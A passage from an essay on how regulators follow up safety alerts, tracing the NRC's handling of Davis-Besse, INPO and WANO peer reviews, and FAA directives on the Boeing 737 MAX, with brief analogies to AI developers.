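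The NRC sent Davis-Besse a closeout letter on November 29, 1999. It closely followed the NRC's standard form for these letters and contained little about the plant. It omitted damage to nozzles from resin beads in the cooling water, a subject the NRC had raised in 1997, although Davis-Besse had had a resin accident in April 1998. The letter also left out the usual warning that an inspection might follow, and no inspection took place.

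The NRC accepted a group's reply as Davis-Besse's own, and so closed an alert for the plant without learning much about it. Joint replies save everyone work, and an AI developer whose sandbox runs on common software would probably like its supplier to reply for it. The supplier can describe the software, but only the developer can report what is running on its own servers.

### Bulletin 2001-01 and the negotiated date

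In the spring of 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles. A crack along a nozzle usually only leaks, but one around it can break the nozzle off and let cooling water escape through the hole left in the vessel. The NRC and the industry sorted the country's 69 pressurised-water reactors by how closely they resembled Oconee. Five had already found cracking and seven more, including Davis-Besse, were highly susceptible.

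The NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01 that August. Operators of these 12 reactors had 30 days to submit plans for inspecting their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Operators gave acceptable dates for all the highly susceptible reactors except Davis-Besse and one at the D.C. Cook plant. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to inspect in April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown already scheduled for March 31.

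NRC staff had a strong case when they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage at all from that part of the reactor. But the NRC decided that it needed direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, not just evidence from other plants. GAO called this a Catch-22, because nobody could get that proof without shutting down the plant to look.

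The same problem could defeat any alert. An issuer warns an organisation that hasn't had an incident only because its equipment resembles that of one that has. If the issuer won't insist on an inspection until it has proof from inside the organisation, it disregards the resemblance that prompted the alert.

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff used its guidance on licence changes, which has five safety principles. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, and later they doubted that one as well. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it.

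The next day, FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, to slow the cracking. It also offered to designate an operator to start the emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off, and to shut down by February 16, about six weeks earlier than it had planned. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One NRC official later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". NRC staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but they learned afterwards that the company had meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

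The agency also relied on a calculation. It estimated the chance that a nozzle would break off and cause a loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 per year, and used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident would damage the reactor core about once in 370 times. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, which the NRC converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for the seven weeks in question.

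NRC guidance said that the agency would generally refuse a licence change that added 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk, and the estimate was more than five times that. The limit for a temporary relaxation of the rules was about 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. GAO's three consultants, all professors of nuclear engineering or related fields, thought the NRC's figures were too low because they left out corrosion of the head. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

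Why the NRC gave way is still in dispute. The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy, as ENR reported. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, the NRC's chairman, replying for the Commission, accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve, 2003). GAO found no evidence for either side in the agency's records, because nobody had documented the meeting at which the NRC made the decision. FirstEnergy waited a year for the written explanation, which included a four-page evaluation.

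### The cavity

After the February shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found cracked nozzles, much as NRC staff had predicted. In early March, a nozzle tipped sideways as a machine withdrew from it after a repair, although more than six inches of steel should have been holding it. Workers then found a hole next to it, about the size of a pineapple, that went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, had been holding back the water. It was not designed to withstand that pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

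The NRC preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the head failed. If the head had failed, the emergency systems would have had to keep the core from melting.

Bulletin 2001-01 worked in one sense, because it led the plant to inspect its nozzles, and to do so six weeks earlier than the company had wanted. But the NRC had asked about cracks around nozzles and not about corrosion, and its temporary instruction for the bulletin didn't mention boric acid. A plant could therefore have answered every question correctly and still missed the most serious damage to its vessel head. Workers found the cavity because something unexpected happened during a repair.

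There had been signs for years. Workers cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged with acid and rust. In 2000 a company official had a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head, and he said he had shown the report to one of the NRC's two inspectors at the plant. The inspector didn't recall this, and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought it significant anyway.

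An NRC regional inspector who oversaw the refuelling that year told GAO that he didn't know about the agency's bulletins and letters on boric acid. The NRC had sent its warnings to every plant that might need them but had not made sure that they reached the inspectors who would check. An alert system should send its alerts to inspectors as well.

The leak was also too small to set off any alarm. The NRC allowed up to one gallon per minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked at about a fortieth of that rate.

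The speed at which the hole grew became a legal question. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. In February 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new study for an arbitration with its insurer. The consultants concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, though the company's earlier report to the agency had described a much slower process. If the new study was right, the seven extra weeks of operation were more dangerous than anyone had thought. The NRC heard about the study from its resident inspectors at the plant, which supports the practice of stationing inspectors on site.

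### What the reviews found about follow-up

The NRC's task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It concluded that the actions of the agency and the industry had not been effective, because leaks and corrosion had kept recurring despite the many notices. It also found that the NRC had not independently checked what FirstEnergy told it in the autumn of 2001 about earlier inspections of the head. If staff had looked at the plant's own records, they might have realised that nozzles were already leaking.

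FirstEnergy had also failed, and more directly, since running the plant safely was its job. The NRC task force listed leaks that the company never properly repaired, overworked engineers, and managers who treated symptoms to keep the plant producing. Mainly because of cost, FirstEnergy had spent more than a decade putting off a change that would have let workers see the whole head, so they had to inspect it through small openings they called mouse-holes.

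The task force made 51 recommendations, three of which would have changed how the NRC closes a notice. It recommended that the agency verify that licensees have acted on important bulletins and generic letters, both soon after issuing them and in the longer term. It also recommended rules for accepting an answer from an owners' group, including a check that each plant has done what the group promised. The third recommendation was that the agency stop cancelling inspection procedures without considering which past hazard they were meant to control.

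In 2004 GAO also criticized the NRC for tracking whether it had carried out the recommendations without committing to find out whether they worked. Some of the weaknesses, such as poor communication, had persisted after reviews of earlier incidents at other plants identified them. The NRC complained that GAO had overlooked how heavily any regulator must rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. A regulator with 104 reactors to oversee does have to rely on licensees, so it needs to spot-check their answers.

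The Inspector General held a second inquiry into the NRC's oversight of the April 2000 refuelling. The agency was less combative this time. Bell (2004) reports in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that a senior NRC official's memorandum acknowledged an "institutional failure".

### What the NRC changed

From February 2003 the NRC required plants to examine their reactor vessel heads more extensively, and it issued temporary instructions telling its inspectors to oversee the work. It also trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and nozzle cracking. GAO expected the new head inspections and closer oversight of how plants correct their own problems to take at least 200 more hours per reactor per year. GAO concluded that severe corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely to happen again soon.

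Changing the notices went less well. In September 2005, three years after the task force had reported, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that formal tracking of a notice still ended on the day the agency issued it. After that, tracking depended on individual project managers, who could record a plant's progress in any of several partly overlapping databases, or not record it at all. To find out how many plants had acted on a bulletin, an official would have had to gather the information from project managers and other scattered sources. The NRC had written guidance on what had to happen before it closed a notice, but none on where to record that it had happened.

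This was partly a matter of money, because confirming what every reactor in the country did in response costs more than writing to them all. In the 2004 fiscal year, the main office for reactors spent $43,000 and used about six full-time staff on the programme, including compliance work.

The commissioners had also asked staff to find out whether the notices worked. Staff began with a list of 36 bulletins and 68 generic letters and planned to examine between six and ten of the most important, but they couldn't agree on which those were. They eventually examined two notices at 12 plants. One of the notices was a regulatory issue summary, a type that had not been on the list. Staff reported to the commissioners that the notices worked. The NRC's own statistician told the auditors that the sample was far too small to support this, and people who helped choose it said that colleagues' preconceptions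 had influenced the choice. Staff replied that they had only meant to do a case study. One senior executive said that his confidence in the programme came from many years of using it.

The Inspector General recommended a consistent method of tracking every notice from start to closure, and NRC staff generally agreed. By 2013 the agency was publishing lists of open and closed items and updating them quarterly, according to the NRC's *Generic Communications*. The lists seem to have been organized by issue rather than by plant, so a reader could see that the NRC was still working on a problem but probably not which plants had yet to fix it.

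The NRC can still demand sworn answers under its newest rules, Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for reactors. The wording is much the same as before, as shown in the version of eCFR's *Information requests* current in June 2026. The NRC has to justify the burden of a request unless it is checking that a plant complies with its existing licence. That exception is useful for alerts because the agency can ask whether a plant has done what it already has to do without first justifying the burden. The NRC's index of *Regulatory Issue Summaries* has a heading for 2026, so the agency still has a place for at least the mildest notices.

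### How long to keep a case open

The NRC handled the restart of Davis-Besse quite differently from the two generic letters. It set up a special panel, which wrote a checklist of what FirstEnergy had to resolve before the reactor could run again. The company had to replace the vessel head, correct the programmes that had let the corrosion happen, and show that the plant and its staff were ready. It also replaced the plant's management. The NRC reviewed whether the company had found all the causes of the management failures, whether it had taken suitable action, and whether that action was working.

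The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. This is more than 5,000 times the maximum daily fine for a violation, so the company's strongest reason to satisfy the inspectors was surely to get the reactor running again. In February 2004 the NRC still doubted that improvements in the company's approach to safety would last. It let the plant restart in March, on the condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years.

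The NRC's experience with cracked nozzles suggests that an issuer should not simply keep alerts open until it is certain. The NRC kept the subject open, in a sense, from 1991 to 2002, while the reactors kept running. In 2001 it asked for much the same information as in 1997. Each new round of questions gave the impression that somebody was dealing with the problem, and let the plants keep operating while the NRC waited for answers.

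Delay in closing an alert matters most when nothing is keeping the hazard under control. The Davis-Besse reactor was off after 2002, so every month of delay cost the company money but put nobody at risk. In the 1990s, delay cost the companies nothing, and any risk fell on people who lived near the plants. An issuer that expects a repair to take years should therefore demand a temporary safeguard at once and confirm that it exists. The NRC failed to confirm that FirstEnergy's dedicated operator was in place.

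There are good reasons not to shut everything down at the first warning. Most of the country's reactors did not have a hole in the lid, and the NRC could not have closed all 69 because of one crack in France. France, which had stricter checks, did not close all its reactors either.

After the restart, the NRC went on checking Davis-Besse for five years. Its inspectors examined the reactor vessel, and the agency reviewed 20 independent assessments by outside organisations. In 2009, the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems behind the corrosion.

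## The nuclear industry's own alerts and peer inspections

American nuclear companies also warn each other through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry set it up in 1979, after an accident that a good alert could probably have prevented. INPO has no legal power, but its follow-up is stricter on paper than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's was in the 1990s. Plants must act on its most important warnings, and it sends people to check whether they have.

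### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant lost the water supply to its steam generator. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve then stuck open, so the reactor kept losing cooling water after the pressure had fallen. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

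The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. With the valve stuck open, the water level in the tank rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators seem to have trusted the level, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and a backup valve was shut after about 20 minutes, so the event remained a near miss.

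The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated. Neither told other utilities what their operators should do in the same situation, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission). An internal memo at Babcock & Wilcox said that at full power the same event might well have damaged the fuel. A senior engineer there asked for more precise instructions to operators 13 months before the accident, but his warning "fell between the cracks". An NRC official raised the problem in January 1978. That April, an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis. The company took nine months to answer him and never told its customers.

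On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators saw the level in the pressurizer rising and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours and left much of the reactor core without water. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. A two-sentence alert warning them not to cut the flow might have been enough to prevent the damage.

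Someone at the plant would still have had to read it. The President's Commission found that the people at Three Mile Island who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions for screening them. A report could take several months to reach the training department and then sit on a desk for several more. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

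The plant had also had its own warning a year earlier, when a relief valve stuck open. In response, the plant added an indicator light to the control room, but the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve. On the day of the accident, the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. A reviewer checking the paperwork would have judged the repair complete, and so would an inspector checking whether the light came on.

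The President's Commission recommended that the industry police its own standards and suggested the newly created INPO for the job. It also recommended that operating experience be shared quickly with "affected parties" and that any changes to plants be made "according to realistic deadlines".

### From an event to a recommendation

INPO describes its work in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO's 22 members include every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Members must report their events to INPO. Reports on the most urgent events are due within six business days of discovery, in tentative form if necessary, and complete reports on routine events are due within 90 days.

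INPO staff screen each report for significance and for whether other plants could have the same problem. Reports that are broadly relevant may become INPO Event Reports, which have four levels.

| Level | What it contains | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, a critical issue or a bad trend | Evaluate the recommendations and take appropriate action |
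| 2 | Recommendations on a concern that affects many plants | Evaluate the recommendations and take appropriate action |
| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons | Nothing specific, though they should review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a trend in equipment or human performance | Nothing specific, though they should review it and act where appropriate |

The grading deals with the problem that people stop reading any issuer's alerts if everything is urgent. It also makes a warning's status clear. The NRC's bulletins and generic letters left licensees free to decline the work, whereas a Level 1 or Level 2 recommendation becomes a lasting industry standard. A plant that does the work but lets it lapse three years later falls short of a standard that still applies, so nobody has to reopen the old alert.

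In 2016, for example, INPO noticed a rise in events in which reactor operators got the fundamentals of their job wrong. Its staff visited more than 20 stations over the next two years to watch operators in training and at work, and INPO issued a Level 1 report, *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*, with numbered recommendations. An alliance of utilities called USA ran a joint project to help its members respond. The alliance had a problem with Recommendation 6, and its board raised it with INPO's leadership, which resolved it "in the industry's favor" and reduced the hours of work involved. Three of the alliance's stations were then evaluated, and none of the report's recommendations was marked unsatisfactory at any of them.

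INPO says that operators' performance has since improved, and credits the visits and the report. That is plausible, but INPO chose the stations it visited because they were contributing to the bad trend, and some of them would probably have had a better year anyway.

### The visiting teams

Each American plant gets a major visit about every two years. The visits alternate between a full peer review by 18 to 25 people and a smaller visit by a basic team of four, with the team's size depending on how well the plant is doing. Many of the visitors work at other plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. Borrowing staff is a cheap way to get expertise, and an engineer who maintains the same pumps at their own plant will know which steps people skip.

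According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, the visiting team checks whether the plant's response to Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has been effective. It also watches operating crews deal with simulated emergencies. This would have been a very good way to test whether a plant had acted on the 1977 warning, because a team could simulate a stuck relief valve and see whether the crew left the pumps running, without relying on training records.

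However, two years is a long time to wait for a check, and INPO's chapter gives deadlines for reporting an event but none for carrying out a recommendation. This may be acceptable for a slow decline in operators' skills, but not for a fault that could cause an accident next week. INPO partly compensates by continuously monitoring data from the plants, with one person responsible for about six stations. The data can reveal a growing maintenance backlog, but are unlikely to show that a plant has quietly skipped one recommendation out of eight.

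The visiting inspectors also have reasons to be lenient. Somebody from the plant they are inspecting may inspect theirs next year. Their employers fund INPO through membership dues, and utility executives fill most seats on its board. INPO also has a council of outsiders, but its role is only advisory.

General inspections do not find everything either. The owner of Davis-Besse belonged to INPO throughout the years in which leaking acid ate a cavity in the plant's reactor lid, but whatever INPO's teams told the plant did not prevent the damage. Workers found the cavity in 2002, and INPO began a dedicated programme of visits on such leaks in 2003.

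### Pressure without legal force

INPO gives each station an overall score from 1 to 5 and reports the results in person to the utility's chief executive. This is probably effective because plant managers who put off repairs to save money have usually had some encouragement from their superiors, and the chief executive can change that.

If the company still does nothing, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board of directors. The company may have to explain itself to the heads of other utilities, who sit on INPO's board. INPO can put a weak station in a category called Special Focus and require it to carry out a recovery plan. The final step is to suspend the company's membership.

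INPO members that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to give the insurer its evaluation reports. The insurer looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant, and the evaluations influence what members pay. An advantage of this arrangement is that it doesn't rely on people to confront their colleagues. The insurer has its own reason to read the reports carefully because it will have to pay if a plant has an expensive accident.

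The regulator, the NRC, backs up INPO's system. INPO keeps its findings from the public, but it does not let members use this confidentiality to hide violations. If a team finds something that the law requires the plant to report, INPO tells the plant's managers and, if they don't report it, makes sure the NRC finds out. NRC staff can also watch some evaluations if the plant agrees. A company that left INPO would still have to deal with the NRC, which would presumably look closely at why it had left.

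This threat is only as strong as the regulator's willingness to act. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, took the title of *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* from a 1987 complaint by an NRC official, who thought that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". POGO is a committed critic of the NRC, but the agency's reluctance to shut Davis-Besse in 2001 suggests that the complaint had some basis.

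### Across borders

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work for plants around the world. It has four regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* says that these reports contain recommendations that members "are expected to implement", and that visiting teams evaluate how effective each station's actions were. A second series, the Significant Event Reports, is advisory. WANO's Peter Prozesky went further in the EPRI Journal (2017), an electricity research institute's magazine, and called the SOER recommendations mandatory. He said that teams also check them at new reactors before fuel is loaded.

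Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO has moved towards a full review of each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. The American evaluations that passed the three stations graded each recommendation separately. This is the right approach, because a plant can complete the easy recommendations and neglect the one that matters. But WANO does not appear to publish how many recommendations its teams find unfinished, either for individual plants or in total.

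WANO could presumably count its own unfinished recommendations, since it already analyses its peer reviews in bulk. It has completed more than 1,000 reviews in 35 years and has used AI to search them for early signs of trouble, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. This work produced about 60 indicators, on which plants get quarterly feedback.

WANO also has trouble with "silent" units, which Prozesky described as going a whole year without reporting an event. Prozesky said that WANO works with these units on their reporting. A reactor has thousands of parts, so a year without reports is more likely to mean that problems went unreported than that nothing worth reporting went wrong.

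Members cannot always share event reports, even when they want to. INPO's policy is to send all of its reports to WANO, but it says that increasingly complex US export control rules have reduced what it can send.

Governments have their own channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Their *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* describes the system's purpose as sharing timely and detailed information on events so that they are less likely to happen again at other plants. The agencies counted 246 reports from member states between 2015 and 2017. With more than 400 reactors in the world, that is roughly one report a year for every five reactors.

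The system circulates lessons outside the organization that learned them, which Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC failed to do in 1978. Neither agency can order a reactor operator to change anything, so each country decides how to respond. A national regulator may turn a report into a requirement or may just file it. The system is still useful, since a small country with two reactors will see very few events of its own. But its reports are closer to INPO's Level 3 notices than to tracked alerts with actions attached.

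### Why the companies went along with it

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, treats the nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. The title refers to his main explanation, which is that an accident at the worst plant in the country would hurt the owners of the best one, because the public and politicians would not distinguish between them. Well-run utilities therefore had a selfish reason to care how other utilities trained their operators. INPO gives the same reason for its members' continuing support.

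Plenty of industries share a reputation and do nothing of the kind, so this can't be the whole story. The nuclear companies had just watched one of their number lose a reactor, at a cost that the President's Commission put at more than $1 billion. There were few of them, and all of them joined, so nobody could gain by staying out. Most sold electricity in their own territories and had little to fear from showing a visitor around. (Some of them now compete, and INPO reports that they still value the sharing.)

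Much of what INPO asks for also earns companies money, because a plant with well-trained operators and sound equipment breaks down less and sells more power. INPO says the median American plant now has a capability factor above 93%, meaning that it is able to produce more than 93% of its potential output. It is much easier to get companies to follow a recommendation that will raise their revenue within a few years than one that only costs them money.

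The members of the Frontier Model Forum have the same motive, since a disaster at one AI company could bring restrictions on all six. But they compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose from letting each other inspect them.

### Ratings the public cannot see

INPO's members may not share its reports outside their organisations, except for the agreed copies for the insurer, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. People who live near a reactor can't find out its score on INPO's scale of 1 to 5.

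INPO defends confidentiality with the usual argument that its teams depend on frank conversations with plant workers. Publicity could also distort the scores, because evaluators may hesitate to give a bad score if they know it will be on the news.

The drawback is that outsiders have to take the results on trust. INPO publishes industry-wide figures, and most are good, although it admits that its plan to halve the number of consequential events from the 2021 level is proving difficult. These figures don't show whether one plant has ignored a recommendation for six years, or separate INPO's influence from that of the NRC, which inspected the same plants over the same decades. Without the text of Recommendation 6, for example, a reader can't tell whether INPO changed it to remove pointless paperwork or gave in to members who found the work expensive.

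The IAEA's experience suggests that peer inspection can continue when some of its results are public. The agency sends teams to review how safely plants operate, and the British government has posted one team's report, on the Torness plant in Scotland, on its website. The IAEA also reports that by the time of a follow-up mission, usually 18 months later, plants had resolved more than 95% of the findings or were making satisfactory progress on them. "Satisfactory progress" is a broad category, so the figure would be more useful if it counted the two groups separately. Even so, INPO and WANO publish nothing comparable.

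There may be a trade-off between publishing a plant's faults and requiring it to fix them. The Torness report describes acting on the team's recommendations as "entirely discretionary", in the IAEA's words, and a plant can accept having its faults published when nobody will insist that it fix them. INPO does insist, and its members may have agreed to that partly in return for secrecy.

INPO's confidentiality still looks excessive. INPO could publish how many recommendations its teams judged unsatisfactory each year and how long plants took to correct them, without naming plants or quoting operators. It could also let the NRC, which already receives some of its data, see each plant's record. Neither step would make operators less willing to discuss equipment faults with INPO's teams.

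## Aviation: airworthiness directives and safety recommendations

When a fault turns up in one American airliner, two federal agencies can warn the operators of all the others. The FAA, which regulates aviation, can issue an airworthiness directive that requires an inspection or repair on every aircraft of the same design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, so it can only recommend changes. It grades the responses to its recommendations and publishes the grades, whereas INPO keeps its scores for nuclear plants private.

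Operators must do the work that an airworthiness directive specifies, but they have no general duty to tell the FAA that they have done it. By contrast, a nuclear plant that received an NRC bulletin had to answer it but could decline to do the work. Directives are a very good way to get a specified job done on many machines, but whether the job removes the danger depends on what the FAA specified. An airline could comply with one directive on the Boeing 737 MAX in an hour and still be flying an aircraft with a fatal software fault.

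### Directives as law

The rules for directives are in Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002). The FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product, such as an aircraft, engine or propeller, has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It does not need proof that any particular aircraft has the fault, whereas the NRC decided in 2001 that it needed such proof about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant before it could shut the plant down.

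A directive can require inspections, repairs or operating limits, and it sets a compliance time for each requirement. This may be a number of days, or the FAA may require the work "before further flight". An operator who misses the deadline can legally keep the aircraft parked but commits a new violation with every flight, so the operator loses normal use of the aircraft until it complies. Operators can usually fly an overdue aircraft to a repair shop, but the FAA can refuse permission if that flight would be unsafe.

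Anyone may propose a different fix or deadline if it would provide an acceptable level of safety. The proposal normally goes to the operator's FAA inspector, who may add comments, and then to the manager of the FAA office named in the directive. The operator can use this "alternative method of compliance" only if the manager approves it. The office can also tell other operators which alternatives it has accepted.

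Under Part 39, a directive still applies to a modified aircraft, even if the owner believes the modification has solved the problem. If the modification interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative, and must either show that the modification eliminated the unsafe condition or propose specific actions to address it.

### The record that goes with the aircraft

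Each owner or operator must keep a record of the current status of every directive that applies to the aircraft. eCFR's *Maintenance records* (section 91.417) requires the entry to give the directive's number and revision date, and the method of compliance. If the directive requires repeated action, such as an inspection at regular intervals, the entry must also state when the next action is due. A repeating directive stays open for the aircraft, unlike the generic letters that the NRC closed for Davis-Besse.

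Owners may discard most records of routine maintenance after a year, or earlier if someone repeats the work. But they must keep a record of the status of airworthiness directives for as long as they own the aircraft, and hand it over when they sell. The buyer can then see which hazards earlier owners dealt with, and how. A developer that takes over another company's test environment presumably gets no comparable record.

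The FAA and the NTSB may both inspect an aircraft's maintenance records. The FAA's guidance circular *AC 43-9C* (1998) warns that missing records may make the airworthiness certificate invalid, which can ground the aircraft. The owner therefore bears the burden of proof, and an aircraft that was repaired properly but has no record of the repair is legally in about the same position as one that was never repaired.

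Compliance records are scattered among aircraft owners. Part 39 doesn't require owners to report compliance to the FAA, so the agency can't necessarily look up how many aircraft still need a repair. The FAA depends on inspectors to read the records and act on what they find, which they don't always do. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that the FAA had repeatedly let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of aircraft "in an unknown airworthiness condition" for several years.

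### An hour's work on the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The plane's flight computers ran software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was supposed to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On this flight the reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

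On November 7 the FAA sent an emergency directive to all known US owners and operators of the type. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave them three days to revise two chapters of the flight manual. The revisions covered what pilots should do if the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, started moving without their command. The FAA estimated that the work would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft, or $3,825 for the 45 aircraft on the US register.

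An airline that added the new text to its manuals had complied with the directive. Its records would correctly list the directive's number and the method of compliance, and an outside inspector could confirm the work by opening the manual. Even that inspection, the second-highest level of closure, would have found nothing wrong, although the software still relied on one sensor and could still push the nose down repeatedly.

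The FAA called the directive "interim action" and said it might consider further rules later. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency the following year, told Congress that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent remedy was a design change. But an operator's record had no separate status for a temporary measure, so it showed the directive as a requirement the operator had met. Once every operator had met it, nobody outside Boeing and the FAA had anything left to do.

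One problem with the directive, even as a temporary measure, was that it didn't mention MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, FAA staff had included the name in a draft and then removed it. Dickson explained that using a system name that wasn't in the pilots' manuals could have confused them in an emergency, when they needed to recognise and respond to the moving stabilizer rather than work out the cause.

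Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive's long list of possible symptoms did not point clearly to an MCAS failure, and that the symptoms differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The FAA also hadn't required any training. Her argument seems stronger, because people follow an instruction more reliably when they know what it is for. The FAA's approach lasted three days, until November 10, when Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS after many of them had asked for information. Most 737 MAX crews then learned for the first time that the system existed.

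### The FAA's own estimate

The House Transportation Committee reports that on December 3, 2018, FAA engineers estimated that the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, during its life of about 30 years if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The estimate already took account of the emergency directive, so it was close to a check on the effectiveness of the FAA's own alert. It indicated that a large part of the hazard would remain even if every operator complied.

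An FAA review board in Seattle saw the estimate on December 11. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision to wait, saying that "pilots are part of the system" and that aircraft designers rely on them in many other emergencies. He also said he was not familiar with the estimate's details. The FAA did not answer the committee's question about who had known about the estimate at the time.

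The decision looks less reckless given what the estimate implied for the next few months. The committee describes the estimate as one crash every two years, which is an average for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Only a few hundred were in service at the time. If each aircraft carried the same risk every year, the chance of a crash before July 2019 was very roughly 2 or 3%. An official could persuade himself that this was tolerable, although it is a large risk to accept for a few months of normal service when a crash would probably kill everyone on board.

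The estimate was also probably much too low. The engineers assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, a result he called "catastrophic", and Boeing had not told the FAA. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes how the FAA's method turns subjective judgments into very precise figures, in this case 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. That precision may have made the guess about pilots look more reliable than it was.

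In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air accident to two senior members of the House committee as a "one-off". On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft with the same software since the first crash. The House report argues that these deliveries added to the danger. An alert about a design fault should probably cover new products as well as those already in use, since otherwise the number of affected machines can grow before the fault is fixed.

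The Transportation Department's inspector general later made seven recommendations about how the FAA handles such decisions, and the FAA accepted them all, according to HSToday. They included documenting how the FAA decides whether to ground a fleet, updating the handbook for its risk estimates, and training the engineers who make those estimates and the managers who review them. These changes would be of little use unless someone is responsible for reopening a directive when an estimate comes out as badly as the one in December 2018.

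### Before further flight

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, and kept it on the ground for more than 20 months. It set the terms for its return in a second directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which it issued on November 18, 2020. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, the operator had to do all of the following:

1. Install new flight control software on both flight computers and confirm that the correct part number appeared on each.
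2. Revise the flight manual, which included removing the text that the 2018 directive had required.
3. Install new display software, which warns the pilots when the two angle sensors disagree.
4. Reroute the wiring that controls the stabilizer so that certain wires are far enough apart.
5. Test the angle sensors.
6. Make a readiness flight before any other flight, then fix any mechanical problem that came up.

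The FAA also concluded, with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and the European Union, that airline pilots needed special training in a full flight simulator. It cancelled any alternative methods of compliance that operators had agreed with it under the 2018 directive. This was sensible, because a method accepted in place of a manual page might not be an adequate replacement for new software.

Boeing had changed MCAS to require readings from both sensors and to switch off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and it can't move the stabilizer too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the control column alone. The aircraft's safety therefore depends much less on how fast a startled pilot follows a checklist.

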